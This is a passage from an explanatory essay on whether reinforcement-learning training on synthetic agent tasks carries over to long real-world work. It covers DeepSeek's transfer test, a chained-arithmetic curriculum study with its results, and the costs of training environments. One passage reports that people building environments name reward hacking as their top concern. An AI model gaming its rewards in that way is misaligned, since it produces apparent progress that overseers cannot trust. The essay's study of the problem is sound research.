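For the test, DeepSeek started with a version of its model trained by imitation and applied reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service conversations, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test how well agents operate unfamiliar software through a common interface. The training used no environments or tools from these three benchmarks. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code, did no better on them than the imitation-trained model.

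This is good evidence that training on synthetic tasks can improve performance in new environments, and that more training on real search and code does not automatically do so. But it also fits the view that gains stay within similar kinds of work. The synthetic tasks required the agent to call unfamiliar tools until a set of conditions held, and the benchmarks require much the same, while search and coding use different tools and habits. The comparison also involves models with different training histories, and DeepSeek did not break down the results by how long a person would take to do each task. The experiment therefore supports the claim that gains carry over to new environments within one kind of work, but leaves open whether they extend to work that lasts days.

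### Chaining short problems into long ones

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested length directly by linking school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset so that each answer fed into the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter earns $12 an hour for 50 minutes, which makes $10. The wallet in the next problem costs ten times that amount, and that problem's answer, 5, becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third. The model sees the whole chain at once and earns a reward only if the last answer is right.

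The curriculum trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five in turn, with 200 steps at each length. Other copies received the same amount of computing on single problems only, on a random mixture of all five lengths, or on chains of five only. The table gives the percentage of chains each model solved, by chain length. No model trained on chains of six.

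| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 | 0.00 |
| Single problems only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 | 0.25 |
| Random mixture | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chains of five only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 3.22 | 1.49 | 0.25 |
| Curriculum | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 | 3.53 |

The untrained model solved 82.79% of single problems but only 35.06% of chains of two, compared with the 68.5% expected if its errors were independent. Carrying an intermediate result forward is therefore a separate skill, and more practice on single problems barely improved it. So the recipe can produce a policy that masters every short task in its training but fails when the tasks depend on one another.

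Training on the random mixture gave much worse results than no training, even on the lengths in the mixture. This is probably because the run became unstable, so the result is weak evidence against mixtures, which did well in other experiments.

The gains carried over to harder mathematics. On AIME 2024, with 32 attempts at each question, the share of correct answers rose from 5.10% to 10.52% (49 to 101 of 960). Ordinary training on single problems reached 6.88%. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Scores fell slightly on geometry and on a puzzle based on the Game of Life.

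Motwani and colleagues also tested whether the model had gained new skills or only become more reliable. They gave each model 128 attempts at chains of six, seven and eight problems. The model trained the ordinary way did no better than the untrained model, while the one trained with the curriculum did considerably better. This differs from the single-example result in mathematics, where training mostly drew out an ability the model already had.

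Their theory builds on the exploration argument. Direct training on a long chain rarely succeeds at first, so the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the chain's length. A curriculum adds one step at a time, after the earlier ones have become reliable. To finish with a 50% success rate on a ten-step chain, each step has to reach about 93%. Near that point, training needs a batch on the order of 14 attempts, and the batch grows only in proportion to the chain's length. The proof assumes that each step has its own parameters and that the model forgets nothing it has learned.

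Training can also work with fairly few long examples. Another test kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the share of long chains. Training sets with moderately more short chains than long ones reached the same accuracy as an even split, but they needed more computing.

These chained problems are still far from a day's work. A person can solve five arithmetic problems in a few minutes, but after the whole curriculum the model solved chains of five less than 10% of the time. It would have solved 47% if its errors on each problem had been independent. A chain also states every step in advance, while someone moving a billing system has to work out what the steps are. The experiment is strong evidence that models need separate training on long tasks and that this training can be built from short problems, but it is much weaker evidence about work with unclear goals.

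### What laboratories disclose

Few laboratories publish the mixture of tasks they train on. DeepSeek's is among the most detailed counts, with 85,267 agent tasks of four kinds:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real | Collected |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Collected |
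| General tool use | 4,417 | Synthetic | Generated |

About 95% of DeepSeek's tasks ran in real environments, though nearly two-thirds of them came from a generator. DeepSeek trained on everything in one reinforcement-learning stage, partly because training in several stages can cause forgetting. It therefore didn't follow the recipe's order of synthetic tasks first and real ones second.

In a 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain gathered views from 18 people at laboratories and companies that build training environments. They report that laboratories began with mathematics and code and now want more office tasks, such as updating customer records or filing expense reports. Demand is also growing for longer tasks that run across several applications. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, which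 partly agrees with Hu, Zhu and colleagues.

Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, and a few complex software tasks sell for about $20,000. A detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Laboratories want tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and may retire them once it solves them about 70% of the time. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 each, Mechanize's 11 million day-long tasks would cost between $2.2 billion and $22 billion, and day-long tasks probably cost more than average.

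The people interviewed worried more about quality than quantity. Their most common concern was reward hacking, and one researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026), a project that builds environments for computer-use agents, also prioritizes fidelity over "sheer count".

Some companies also train models on data from real use. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks. According to 张, Charlie O'Neill of the training company Baseten described a loop that tests Cursor's Composer model every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved. O'Neill also warned that reinforcement learning adds little new knowledge, although it causes less forgetting than imitation. That limits what a short stage of training on real tasks can teach a model about an unfamiliar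 workplace.

### Why progress on long tasks doesn't confirm the recipe

Synthetic tasks are only one possible reason an agent in 2026 can do work that its 2025 predecessor could not. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) credit the major recent gains to more computing for reinforcement learning, but add that pretraining also kept improving. They note that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs, while OpenAI kept pace using an older base model. OpenAI's case is better evidence for reinforcement learning because the base model stayed the same, but it doesn't separate the effect of synthetic tasks from that of real ones, or the effect of more tasks from that of more computing.

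Millidge estimated that adding large amounts of synthetic reasoning text between pretraining and reinforcement learning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final ability. If so, a comparison that starts after the text is added misses most of what synthetic data contributed. Starting the comparison earlier would mistake the text's effect for an effect of the reinforcement learning environments.

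The software around the model also affects its score. BrowseComp is a set of research questions that can take hundreds of steps on the web. DeepSeek's model scored 51.4 on it with no special handling, and 67.6 when a program deleted the earlier tool calls each time the model's working memory filled up. The model was unchanged, so anyone comparing two releases could mistake such a gain for the result of better training.

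### An experiment that would separate the causes

A laboratory could settle much of this by comparing the same four policies as the test protocol for overfitting (untrained, synthetic only, real only and two-stage). Every run would start from the same checkpoint and use the same surrounding software and total compute, with a few hundred real tasks for the real stage. The laboratory would repeat the synthetic runs with 20, 200 and 2,000 environments, holding the number of attempts fixed to isolate the effect of breadth. It would then test every policy on held-out real tasks from organisations and software not used in training, grouped by whether a person needs an hour, a day or a week to complete them.

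The different views predict different results on the longest tasks:

| View | Effect of more synthetic environments | Effect of synthetic practice before the real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold, as Mechanize expects | Little at first, then a sharp rise | Large once there are thousands of environments |
| Steady gains, in line with Greenblatt's argument | A gradual rise with no jump | Moderate, and growing slowly |
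| Local gains, in line with Hu, Zhu and colleagues | A rise only on work that resembles the synthetic tasks | Small on unfamiliar work |

A further claim for the recipe is that synthetic practice makes the real practice more productive. Suppose the original checkpoint completes 10% of the tasks, a copy trained only on synthetic tasks completes 18%, and a copy trained only on real tasks completes 20%. If the two gains simply added up, a copy trained on both would reach 28%. If it reaches 40%, the extra 12 points are the benefit of combining them.

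Measuring that benefit takes many tasks, because it depends on four noisy success rates. With 155 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error on the 12 points would be about 13 points if the results were independent. With 620 tasks, it would be about 6. At $2,000 to $20,000 per task, 620 tasks would cost between $1.2 million and $12.4 million, little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed. A university group could run a smaller version with an open model and tasks of one to four hours. Success on those would not prove that the recipe works for week-long tasks, but a benefit that shrank between one hour and four would be a reason to doubt it.
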